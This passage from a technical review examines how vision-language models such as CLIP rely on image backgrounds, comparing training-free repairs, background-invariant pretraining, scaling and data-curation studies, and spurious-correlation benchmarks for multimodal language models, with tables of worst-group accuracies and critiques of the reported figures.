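With a slight tilt, all four answers are right, but the gull now scores higher in the forest than at sea, so the background shifts its score in the opposite direction. With a strong tilt, removing the "water" also removes nearly everything that distinguished the birds. A failed projection therefore doesn't show that the encoder failed to represent the gull, which makes failure less informative than success here.

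The projection also changes the class offset. In the additive account, the average image embedding $\bar{u}$ contributes $\bar{u} \cdot d$ to every score, and removing $b$ changes that contribution by $-(\bar{u} \cdot b)(b \cdot d)$. If the average embedding has a component towards land, this change shifts every picture's score towards "waterbird", whatever its background.

### Repairs without training

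*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) applies a projection of this kind to the text embeddings. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the image embeddings. Its method, RoboShot, uses a language model to identify which features are likely to mislead the classifier and which should help. It then removes the misleading directions from the image embedding and strengthens the helpful ones. For Waterbirds, the helpful direction can be the difference between the embeddings of "waterbird" and "landbird". If that difference partly encodes water, strengthening it restores some of the background signal that the first step removed.

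In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) shift image embeddings instead of projecting them. Their method, TIE, moves the embeddings of all images with a given background by the same amount along the direction of a text describing that background. The size of the shift comes from images in the dataset's training split. The basic version needs the true background of each test image, while a variant called TIE* estimates it by comparing the image with background prompts.

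Shifting every land picture by the same amount adds the same number to all of their scores. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, TIE therefore amounts to setting separate thresholds for land and water scenes. It can cancel both the class offset and the background effect, so we can't tell from its results which of them caused the errors.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared these methods using the same encoders. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent, were:

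| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Subtracting the averages | 47.2 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | – |
| Text projection (Chuang and colleagues) | 55.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| TIE*, backgrounds guessed | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| TIE, true backgrounds | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| Density-aware translation, backgrounds guessed | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 |
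| Density-aware translation, true backgrounds | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 |

(The published figures for RoboShot on the ResNet-50 contradict each other. The average is 96.05%, the worst group 69.60% and the gap between them 42.45 points.)

On the ViT-L/14, RoboShot did worse than subtracting the averages. The text projection did only 5 points better than subtracting the averages, so most of its gain there could come from the offset. But on the ResNet-50, the projection gained 25 points, compared with 10 for subtracting the averages, so removing the water-land direction probably did weaken the background's influence.

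TIE's 78.8% on the ViT-L/14 is close to the 76% estimated above for separate thresholds, although that estimate used the higher-resolution version of the model and different prompts. On the ResNet-50, TIE reached 53.0%, well below the 73% that ideal thresholds might give. The size of TIE's shifts may have been wrong for that encoder.

#### Density-aware translation

The method in the last two rows works differently, because it compares each test image with labelled images from the dataset. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and also choose 56 reference images per group from the training split. For waterbirds on land, that is every image the split has. They then measure how far the test image $z$ lies from each set of reference images, relative to how tightly the set is packed:

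$$D(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{\text{distance from } z \text{ to its } k\text{th nearest neighbour}}{\text{distance from } o \text{ to its } k\text{th nearest neighbour}}$$

Here $o$ runs over the $k = 10$ reference images closest to $z$. A large $D$ means the image would be an outlier in the group. The method divides the image's similarity to the group's prompt by $D^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda = 10$ for Waterbirds in the version with true backgrounds. A tiny constant added to $D$ prevents division by zero. The method also computes an average score for each class and chooses the answer with the highest score.

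Raising $D$ to the tenth power gives the reference images a large influence on the answer, because a 2% difference in $D$ can outweigh an 8% difference in similarity. Suppose a gull in a forest has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.25 to the prompt for waterbirds on land, and $D$ is 1.02 for the first prompt and 1.00 for the second. The scores are then $0.27/1.02^{10} = 0.22$ and $0.25/1.00^{10} = 0.25$, so the answer changes from "landbird" to "waterbird".

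The researchers describe the method as zero-shot because it doesn't change the encoder's weights. But with 224 labelled pictures and such a large exponent, it behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the examples most like it. Even the version that predicts backgrounds sorts its reference images by their true bird labels. It is therefore not quite fair to compare the method's accuracy with that of text-only methods.

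The labelled images do make the result more useful as an experiment on the cause, though. The frozen ResNet-50 embeddings contained enough information about the birds to classify at least 75% of every group correctly, and the ViT-L/14 embeddings contained enough for 83%. Even with 15% of the reference images assigned to the wrong group, ViT-L/14 still reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%.

#### Choosing the most decisive prompt

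In all of these text-based repairs, a person or a language model must first identify the background as the problem. That is easy on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues designed the dataset to have this problem. Success there confirms that removing a known background signal helps, but the method did not discover the signal.

Ye and colleagues avoid this with SAGE, which works without any mention of backgrounds. For each image, it tries 80 prompt templates and uses the one with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarities. They reason that a prompt affected by the background will give the two classes close similarities.

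The template with the largest score difference can still give the wrong answer. If one template gives a gull in a forest a score of +0.002 and another gives it −0.007, the method picks the second, which is wrong, because its score is larger in magnitude. The score can be large because of the forest or because the template has a large class offset. In support of the method, Ye and colleagues found that templates with larger differences also had higher worst-group accuracy, but they tested this on CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, not background.

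They also compared SAGE with a randomly chosen template and with the average of all 80. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| Model | Standard zero-shot | Random template | All 80 templates | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |

On the ViT-L/14, 12 of the 20 points SAGE gained over the standard prompt could have come from almost any change of wording. On the ResNet-50, where an offset is less likely to explain the result, SAGE did worse than a random template. All three of SAGE's scores are still below 50%.

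#### The same method in different papers

Worst-group accuracy for the same method varies widely between papers. For TIE* on the ViT-L/14, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 61.6%, while Ye and colleagues report 39.1%. Their results also differ for the ViT-B/32 without any repair, at 41.4% and 27.5% respectively. On the ResNet-50, Ye and colleagues found that RoboShot reduced worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 27.6%.

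Prompt wording explains some of this. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues changed only the text that describes the background, from a bare label to "A photo with a spurious feature" followed by the label. RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on the ViT-B/32 rose from 44.4% to 54.4%. The worst-group accuracy of PerceptionCLIP, which first infers the background and then uses it to classify the object, rose from 23.4% to 59.8%. When a new method beats an older one by 10 points, the lead may therefore come from the prompts the researchers gave the older one.

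### Training on top of a frozen encoder

The repairs so far mostly keep the original class prompts, so they are limited by how well the direction $d$ separates the birds. Training can find a direction in the same embedding that separates them better.

Yang and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of their frozen ViT-L/14@336px from 34.0% zero-shot to 58.1% with ERM, 89.7% with a contrastive loss like CLIP's and 90.8% with group DRO. The two best results are well above the 76% that separate thresholds could achieve, so a corrected offset can't explain them. The embedding must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds considerably better than the two class prompts do. These results are probably the strongest evidence that CLIP encodes the type of bird even in images it misclassifies.

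The 32-point gap between ERM and the contrastive loss shows how much the training objective matters. Ordinary training can keep the bias or add to it, even with unlimited data, because the background is useful evidence on a skewed dataset. Land scenes in the Waterbirds training split contain 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds, so the background alone gives odds of 62 to 1 in favour of a landbird. For "waterbird" to be the better answer for a gull in a forest, the bird's features would have to favour it by more than 62 to 1. Requiring such strong evidence is correct for minimizing the average loss, as long as new data have the same skew.

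On water, the split has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. The asymmetry between water and land backgrounds would push a trained classifier towards failing especially on waterbirds on land, regardless of which group CLIP did worst on before. Group DRO counteracts this skew.

If the web links birds to backgrounds less strongly than this, training on Waterbirds teaches CLIP a stronger correlation than it learned in pretraining. That could explain why Zhang and Ré's linear probe did so much worse than zero-shot CLIP on the worst group. Their contrastive adapters are small networks that transform the frozen embeddings, trained to bring each image close to its class's text embedding and to other images of its class. When those other images include gulls at sea, the loss pulls the embedding of a gull in a forest towards theirs, so the adapter has to discount the scenery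 that separates them. Zhang and Ré found that this improved worst-group accuracy without changing the encoder.

Zaazou and Thomas measured how far fine-tuning the encoder itself changes its sensitivity to backgrounds. They took the same birds on land and on water and compared the average embeddings of the two sets, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$:

$$\text{background sensitivity} = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

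The index's denominator is the spread within the sets. After ordinary fine-tuning on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting backgrounds, the index rose from 30.4 to 38.5 for the original CLIP encoder and from 36.8 to 45.1 for SigLIP 2, which means both encoders had become more sensitive to the background.

When 5% of the training images had conflicting backgrounds, fine-tuning CLIP gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 61.6% for the linear probe. When no training images had conflicting backgrounds, fine-tuning reached only 23.8%. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, reached 67.0% with the conflicting images and 22.0% without them.

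Yang and colleagues' results are also better evidence about pretrained CLIP than the 91.3% from Zaazou and Thomas. Zaazou and Thomas took their embeddings from "a fully trained ERM model", so they had probably fine-tuned the encoder first.

### Retraining the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas go further and change the encoder before it meets the skewed data. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), has two stages. In the first, they paste one bird onto $K = 10$ random scenes, embed the pictures with the original encoder $f^*$, and average the results. Scaled to length 1, the average is the bird's *anchor*:

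$$a = \frac{\bar{z}}{\lVert \bar{z} \rVert}, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^*(\text{bird on scene } k)$$

The averaging keeps the bird and partly cancels out the individual scenes. The remaining scenery is similar for every bird, so it doesn't help classify any of them.

In the second stage, they paste the same bird onto five new scenes and train the encoder $f$ to give each picture $x$ an embedding close to the anchor, by minimizing

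$$1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot a}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

They repeat this for about 5,000 birds from CUB, leaving out every photograph in the Waterbirds validation and test splits. Finally, they freeze the new encoder and train a linear probe on Waterbirds.

A gain could come simply from seeing birds on random backgrounds, with no help from the anchors. To test this, they also trained a *data-matched control* on the same composites for the same amount of computation, but with ordinary supervised training on the bird labels. The worst-group accuracies show the effect of each step:

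| Encoder under the linear probe | CLIP, 5% conflicting | CLIP, none conflicting | SigLIP 2, 5% conflicting | SigLIP 2, none conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP is the only one of the three whose accuracy barely depends on whether the probe's training data include conflicting backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas describe this as exceeding 90% with no minority-group examples in training, but only the probe's training data lacked such examples. During BAP, the encoder saw many images of waterbirds in front of random land scenes, made from the same two image collections as Waterbirds.

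For CLIP with no conflicting backgrounds, the control accounts for 47 of the 67 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from varied backgrounds. The anchors add the other 20 points, but the size of their contribution depends on the starting model. With OpenAI's original weights, the control reached 87.4% and BAP 91.1%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of BAP's results.

#### What the anchors add

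Most of the benefit seems to come from mapping many pictures of the same bird to one point, wherever that point is, rather than from the averaging. With $K = 1$, the anchor is the embedding of one bird on one random scene, so none of that scene is averaged out. Worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%, compared with 92.1% for $K = 16$.

A more drastic test supports this. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random perpendicular vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and the encoder still reached 90.2% on Waterbirds. On natural photographs from CounterAnimal, however, its worst-group accuracy was 11.7% for telling bulbuls from bramblings and 7.1% for telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens.

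They attribute the collapse to the loss of CLIP's detailed knowledge about individual birds. That loss may have contributed, but on its own it should leave average accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the averages were far lower, at 23.1% and 14.7%. The probe probably relied on some other cue whose correlation with the labels reversed between training and testing.

With only 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 scenes, BAP's worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the full version. Fifty birds are too few to teach an encoder what separates waterbirds from landbirds in general, so the encoder must have kept most of its original information about birds and stopped relying on the background.

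BAP needs a mask for each bird, but the masks don't have to be accurate. Shaving off the edges of the birds, including some bills and tails, lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy by only about a point. With rectangular boxes, which include some of the original background, worst-group accuracy was 82.5%.

#### Natural photographs

A method trained on pasted birds might learn to detect the edges around them, which natural photographs don't have. BAP was also tested on natural photographs of two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, using a probe trained on photographs in which background and species always matched. It improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders and also did better than the data-matched control. This is better evidence than another test on composite images, although two pairs of birds are a small sample.

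The second test used vehicles from NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. For one task, every car in the probe's training data was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, even though Zaazou and Thomas had left trucks out of the pretraining. They had also left out motorbikes, and the bikes-versus-motorbikes task improved similarly. The encoder had evidently learned something about ignoring the surroundings of vehicles in general.

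BAP also removes much of the encoder's ability to recognize scenes. After BAP on birds, zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of the ocean, from 79% to 5% on rainforests, and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers unfroze the encoder and fine-tuned it on the skewed Waterbirds data, so they recommend keeping it frozen after BAP.

Zero-shot classification gives a view of the new encoder without a trained probe. With the prompts "landbird" and "waterbird", CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and SigLIP 2's from 50.9% to 59.1%. For CLIP, Zaazou and Thomas also give the accuracy for each class after BAP, which was 94% for landbirds and 75% for waterbirds. If half the waterbirds are on land and the worse half scores 72%, the other half must score about 78%. The original encoder's two waterbird groups, by the same reasoning,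 were about 34 points apart. (The class accuracies imply a slightly higher overall average than the paper reports, so they may come from a separate run.)

On these figures, BAP removed most of the background's effect on waterbirds, but the encoder still mislabelled a quarter of them. The remaining errors came mainly from a bias towards "landbird" on both backgrounds, which removing the background signal could not correct.

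## Whether larger models, better data or an added language model reduce the problem

The repairs described so far start from a trained model and need extra information, such as masks, group labels or knowledge of which background is misleading. Better pretraining might reduce the need for them. Two studies have compared large numbers of CLIP-style models to find what makes some more robust. The results of both support selecting training data carefully, but they conflict on model size and the amount of data.

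### Model size and data on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues compared 28 CLIP models on CounterAnimal, a dataset that classes backgrounds as easy or hard based on one CLIP model's accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy on photographs with hard backgrounds. The last two columns of the table below give the drop with OpenAI's 80 prompt templates and the drop on the version of the dataset whose backgrounds were selected using an ImageNet ResNet-50.

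| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Drop, 80 templates | Drop, ResNet-50's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | – | 12.4 |

(The published 80-template figures for ViT-bigG/14 are identical to its single-prompt figures, which looks like a copying error. For ViT-G/14 the paper prints a drop of 10.97, but the two accuracies differ by 9.97.)

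The trend is weaker and less regular when the ImageNet model chose the backgrounds. Some of it also comes from better recognition in general. On the normal scale used for Waterbirds, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.54 for ViT-B/16 to 0.42 for ViT-bigG/14, while the accuracy drop in percentage points roughly halves. Wang and colleagues also adjusted for overall accuracy, using effective robustness, and still found that larger models did better.

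More data from the same source helped much less. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, five times as many pairs, cut the drop by about 1 point for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points for ViT-L/14. Filtered data made a bigger difference. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are both selections from larger pools of web pairs, DFN-2B being the work of a network trained to recognize good pairs. All the models in this table have a ViT-L/14 image encoder:

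| Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Gap on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 0.53 |
| LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 0.52 |
| DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 0.47 |
| DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.40 |

Training on the filtered datasets raises accuracy on both kinds of photograph, and more on the hard ones. As with model size, the benefit looks smaller on the normal scale, especially for DFN-2B.

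### Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, covers 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP-style models. They range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

Their main test of backgrounds is UrbanCars, a set of composite images that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model has to tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture contains a car, a second object and a background, and each of the three can be urban or country, which gives eight groups. The prompts are types of car, such as "sedan" and "sports" for urban cars or "jeep" and "pickup" for country ones, so, unlike "waterbird", they contain no word for a background.

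The table lists the groups, using a traffic light and a cow as examples of the second object. Its last two columns give the rank correlations, across the models, of accuracy with the number of parameters and with the number of training pairs. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Misleading cues | Urban car shown with | Country car shown with | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
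|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Urban scene, traffic light | Country scene, cow | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | Country scene, traffic light | Urban scene, cow | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | Urban scene, cow | Country scene, traffic light | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | Country scene, cow | Urban scene, traffic light | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy over all eight UrbanCars groups is only 0.05, compared with 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy. The correlations with data size are closer together, at 0.41 for UrbanCars worst-group accuracy and 0.59 for ImageNet accuracy.

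Large models often differ from small ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also looked at 11 sets of models that differ only in size. On average, moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.63 points and lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.22 points. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13.

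### Why the studies disagree about size

Four of the same LAION-2B models appear in both studies, so a different choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

| Model | CounterAnimal, hard photographs | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| ViT-G/14 | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0% | 78.4% |

ViT-H/14 is 7 points better than ViT-L/14 on the first test and 24 points worse on the second.

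CounterAnimal's figures are averages over 45 animals, so they can improve while some animals get worse. On LAION-400M, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 reduced the average drop in accuracy from 20.9 to 17.6 points, but the drop grew for 19 of the 45 animals. For dung beetles, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% on earth and fell from 23% to 15% on a human hand. Wang and colleagues did not report accuracy for the single worst combination of animal and background, which was 1.8% for the smaller model and 7.3% for the larger.

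A small drop can also go with very low accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 trained on only 14 million of DataComp's pairs. Its drop was 14.3 points, compared with 22.2 for the same encoder trained on the full set, but it identified only 12% of the hard photographs, while the encoder trained on the full set identified 54%.

UrbanCars, by contrast, can overstate how much a model uses the background because, as on Waterbirds, a class offset alone can produce a low worst-group accuracy. Offsets can change from one model to the next for no obvious reason, which would fit the erratic results. SigLIP 2's accuracy goes from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as model size increases. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests 125 images per group and a standard error of at most about 4.5 points, too small to explain such jumps. The accuracies of all eight groups would show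 how much of the variation comes from class offsets.

The average loss of 4.22 points also depends heavily on one family, Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models. In the nine of 26 comparisons that involve them, the larger model loses 14.9 points on average. In the other 17, it gains 1.5 points on average. Both figures come from the published scores, and the comparisons overlap because Sarridis and colleagues count every pair of sizes within a set. Wang and colleagues tested no SigLIP models.

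The correlation with model size is 0.49 where only the background is misleading, almost the same as where nothing is, but it falls to 0.25 where only the second object is misleading. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the falling correlations to the number of misleading cues, but these figures suggest that the kind of cue is at least as important. For backgrounds alone, the UrbanCars results give little reason to think that larger models stop improving. This doesn't mean that larger models use the background less, because a model can get better at recognizing every car while a misleading background still lowers its accuracy by as much as before.

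The difference between photographs and composites probably has an effect in the same direction. Some of CounterAnimal's hard photographs show animals that are difficult to recognize on any background, and a larger model should be better at telling similar species apart. Its accuracy could therefore drop less on the hard photographs even if the background affected it as much as it affects a smaller model. UrbanCars is less prone to this problem because its makers controlled which cars appeared in which scenes, but pasting can produce images unlike any photograph.

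Prompt wording has some effect too. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 ImageNet templates on UrbanCars, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19. This correlation is still weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both studies suggest that models do better when they process images in finer detail. On UrbanCars, larger patches lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.8 points across seven matched comparisons, and higher resolution raised it by an average of 3.4 points across 25. On CounterAnimal, raising the resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels cut the accuracy drop from 15.1 to 13.2 points.

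### How much the data matter, and what filtering removes

The disagreement about the amount of data is smaller than it looks. Some of the overall correlation comes from models trained on very little data, which do badly at everything. Those trained on the 13-million-pair version of CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web pairs, average 21.2% on UrbanCars but also only 3.8% on ImageNet. Comparing the same encoder on different datasets is more informative. These are worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars:

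| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% |

The larger LAION set adds 14 points with ViT-B/32, which divides the image into coarser patches, but less than one point with ViT-B/16. CommonCrawl-2.5B and MetaCLIP-400M, which also share a source, show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues drew their conclusion about data from ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, so the two studies nearly agree for ViT-B/16.

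In the main comparison on data curation, models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1%. Other results from Sarridis and colleagues make it hard to accept their claim that curation alone explains the 25-point difference.

DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtered DFN data. Its average closely matches that of a single model family, MobileCLIP2, so the encoder and training method may explain part of its lead. DFN-2B, which lacks the extra step, averages 62.8%, only slightly above the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%. The one-billion-pair versions of DataComp, which is filtered, and CommonPool, which is described as unfiltered, both average 62.0%, although the DataComp models score 23 points higher on ImageNet.

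The description of CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered is also doubtful. The OpenCLIP models that fit the description appear to be MetaCLIP models, which were trained on data balanced by topic. If so, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

On CounterAnimal, the case for curation is stronger, because models trained on filtered datasets did better than models with the same encoder trained on unfiltered data. However, the usual filters don't select images by background. DataComp keeps image-caption pairs with high similarity scores from an existing CLIP model, and LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-2B, keeps images with a high predicted aesthetic score. These methods should remove captions unrelated to the image, such as file names or advertising.

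Filtering with CLIP could strengthen a background correlation. In the earlier example, 60% of the photographs captioned "a duck" show a pond. If CLIP gives those photographs higher match scores with the caption, the filter might keep half of them but only a quarter of the others. The share showing a pond would then rise to 75%.

One possible reason the filtered data helps is that cleaner captions teach the encoder to recognize animals better, so it relies less on the scenery. That would fit the large gains on easy photographs. Neither study counted the backgrounds in a random sample of captioned animal images before and after filtering, which would show whether the correlation itself changes.

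### Adding a language model

CLIP can only compare a picture with a list of captions. In a multimodal language model, an image encoder, sometimes CLIP's own, turns the picture into vectors, and a language model takes these vectors and a question as input and generates an answer. The language model might make better use of details of the animal that a single similarity score misses. But it has also learned from text which things usually go together, which could make the problem worse.

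Wang and colleagues tested two early models of this kind, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. To save computation they gave each model 20 candidate names per animal instead of 1,000. The table in which they compare these models with CLIP is also labelled as a 20-name test, but its CLIP rows repeat the results of the 1,000-name test. The correct figures, from the appendix, are at most about 2 points different:

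| Model, 20 names | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 86.4% | 72.1% | 14.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 90.1% | 80.5% | 9.7 |

The smaller percentage-point drops of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 are weak evidence of robustness. Randomly changing 44% of OpenAI CLIP's correct answers to wrong ones would leave it with about 48% accuracy on easy photographs and 40% on hard ones, almost exactly MiniGPT-4's result. LLaVA-1.5 loses a quarter of its accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, compared with a sixth for OpenAI's CLIP. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 are also several years old.

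### Objects that the scene suggests

A model that answers in text can make a different kind of background error, reporting an object that isn't there. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures both this error and the more familiar one of missing an object in an unusual place. For each object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it. An object detector then finds the pictures with the most and least of each of these things, and the model being tested answers questions such as whether the picture contains a fire hydrant.

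Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual places, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on everyday objects from COCO fell from 88.0% to 67.6% without the usual surroundings, and it reported absent objects 26 times as often when those surroundings were present.

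These figures describe the most misleading cue for each object, because the method starts with 32 candidates and keeps the one with the largest effect. This choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the researchers compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance did not explain them. They also warn against using the figures to rank models. Missing labels could be another source of error. If annotators overlooked a small hydrant, a model that detected it would be marked wrong, and such hydrants are more likely in streets than indoors.

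Hosseini and colleagues tried to find where the error arises. When they removed the image vectors that covered an object, the models still often reported the object. The remaining vectors may have carried some information about it, since patches exchange information inside the encoder. The researchers also found a bias in the image encoder's output alone, so the language model is not the only source of the error.

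*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the untreated model reported an object in 56% of pictures that contained its usual surroundings but not the object itself. The rate was 61% when the researchers had masked the object out and 65% when they had filled the gap with new background. The 56% figure is the most reliable of the three because a masked-out object can leave a recognizable outline. Without the corresponding rate for pictures lacking the usual surroundings, it is unclear how much of the 56% comes from the scene and how much from a general tendency to answer "yes".

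The paper also reports worst-group accuracy for three models, with groups defined by whether the object and its usual context are present. Further training with the image encoder frozen raised this accuracy from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. The encoders' output must therefore have contained useful information that the language models had not been using, though worst-group accuracy remained poor.

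### Tests built from a model's own mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in a model's mistakes instead of starting from a list of suspected cues. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious feature, had people check its answers, and generated new images with and without the feature. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present.

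Only 124 questions remained, about 1% of the original errors. The count is strict because a question reached human review only if GPT-4o had identified its own mistake. Background context is one of six kinds of cue and accounts for at most 28% of the questions. An example is answering that a person is wet because they are near a lake. More of the questions involve objects that often appear together or something eye-catching elsewhere in the picture.

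| Model | Original questions | New images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

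GPT-4o's 15.3% is low because the questions were selected from those it had answered incorrectly. The other models also scored below chance, so they often chose the same wrong answer. The larger Llama model scored 4.5 points lower than the smaller one on the new images with the cue, despite scoring 5 points higher on ordinary questions. Comparing these images with ordinary questions exaggerates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions weren't limited to ones that a strong model had answered incorrectly. Comparing the new images with and without the cue is fairer.

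The two studies had different results on whether a warning helps. Telling Llama-3.2-11B to watch for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 35.5% to 50.0%, and a small Qwen model improved by 14 points. Hosseini and colleagues found no meaningful improvement, even when the prompt named the misleading feature. In a multiple-choice test, a warning may simply steer the model away from the most obvious option, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse. Yes-or-no questions about an object have no such option to avoid.

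Fine-tuning may also teach a model to distrust the obvious answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the correlations, and its accuracy on correlations it had not seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They suggest that it learned to avoid shortcuts in general. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which distrust of the obvious answer would explain.

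*MM-SpuBench* (2024), another test of multimodal language models, also concluded that open and closed models rely on spurious cues to varying degrees. Newer models do not always score higher on it. In the 2026 unlearning study, LLaVA-1.6-7B answered 59.7% of the MM-SpuBench questions correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B 73.8% and the more recent Qwen3.5-9B 60.1%.

The newest model in any of these tests is Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. Testing such models on Waterbirds would probably reveal little, as Hosseini and colleagues consider it too easy even for the models they tested. A more useful test would show the same objects in usual and unusual scenes, chosen without consulting any model's answers, and would also include the same scenes without the objects.
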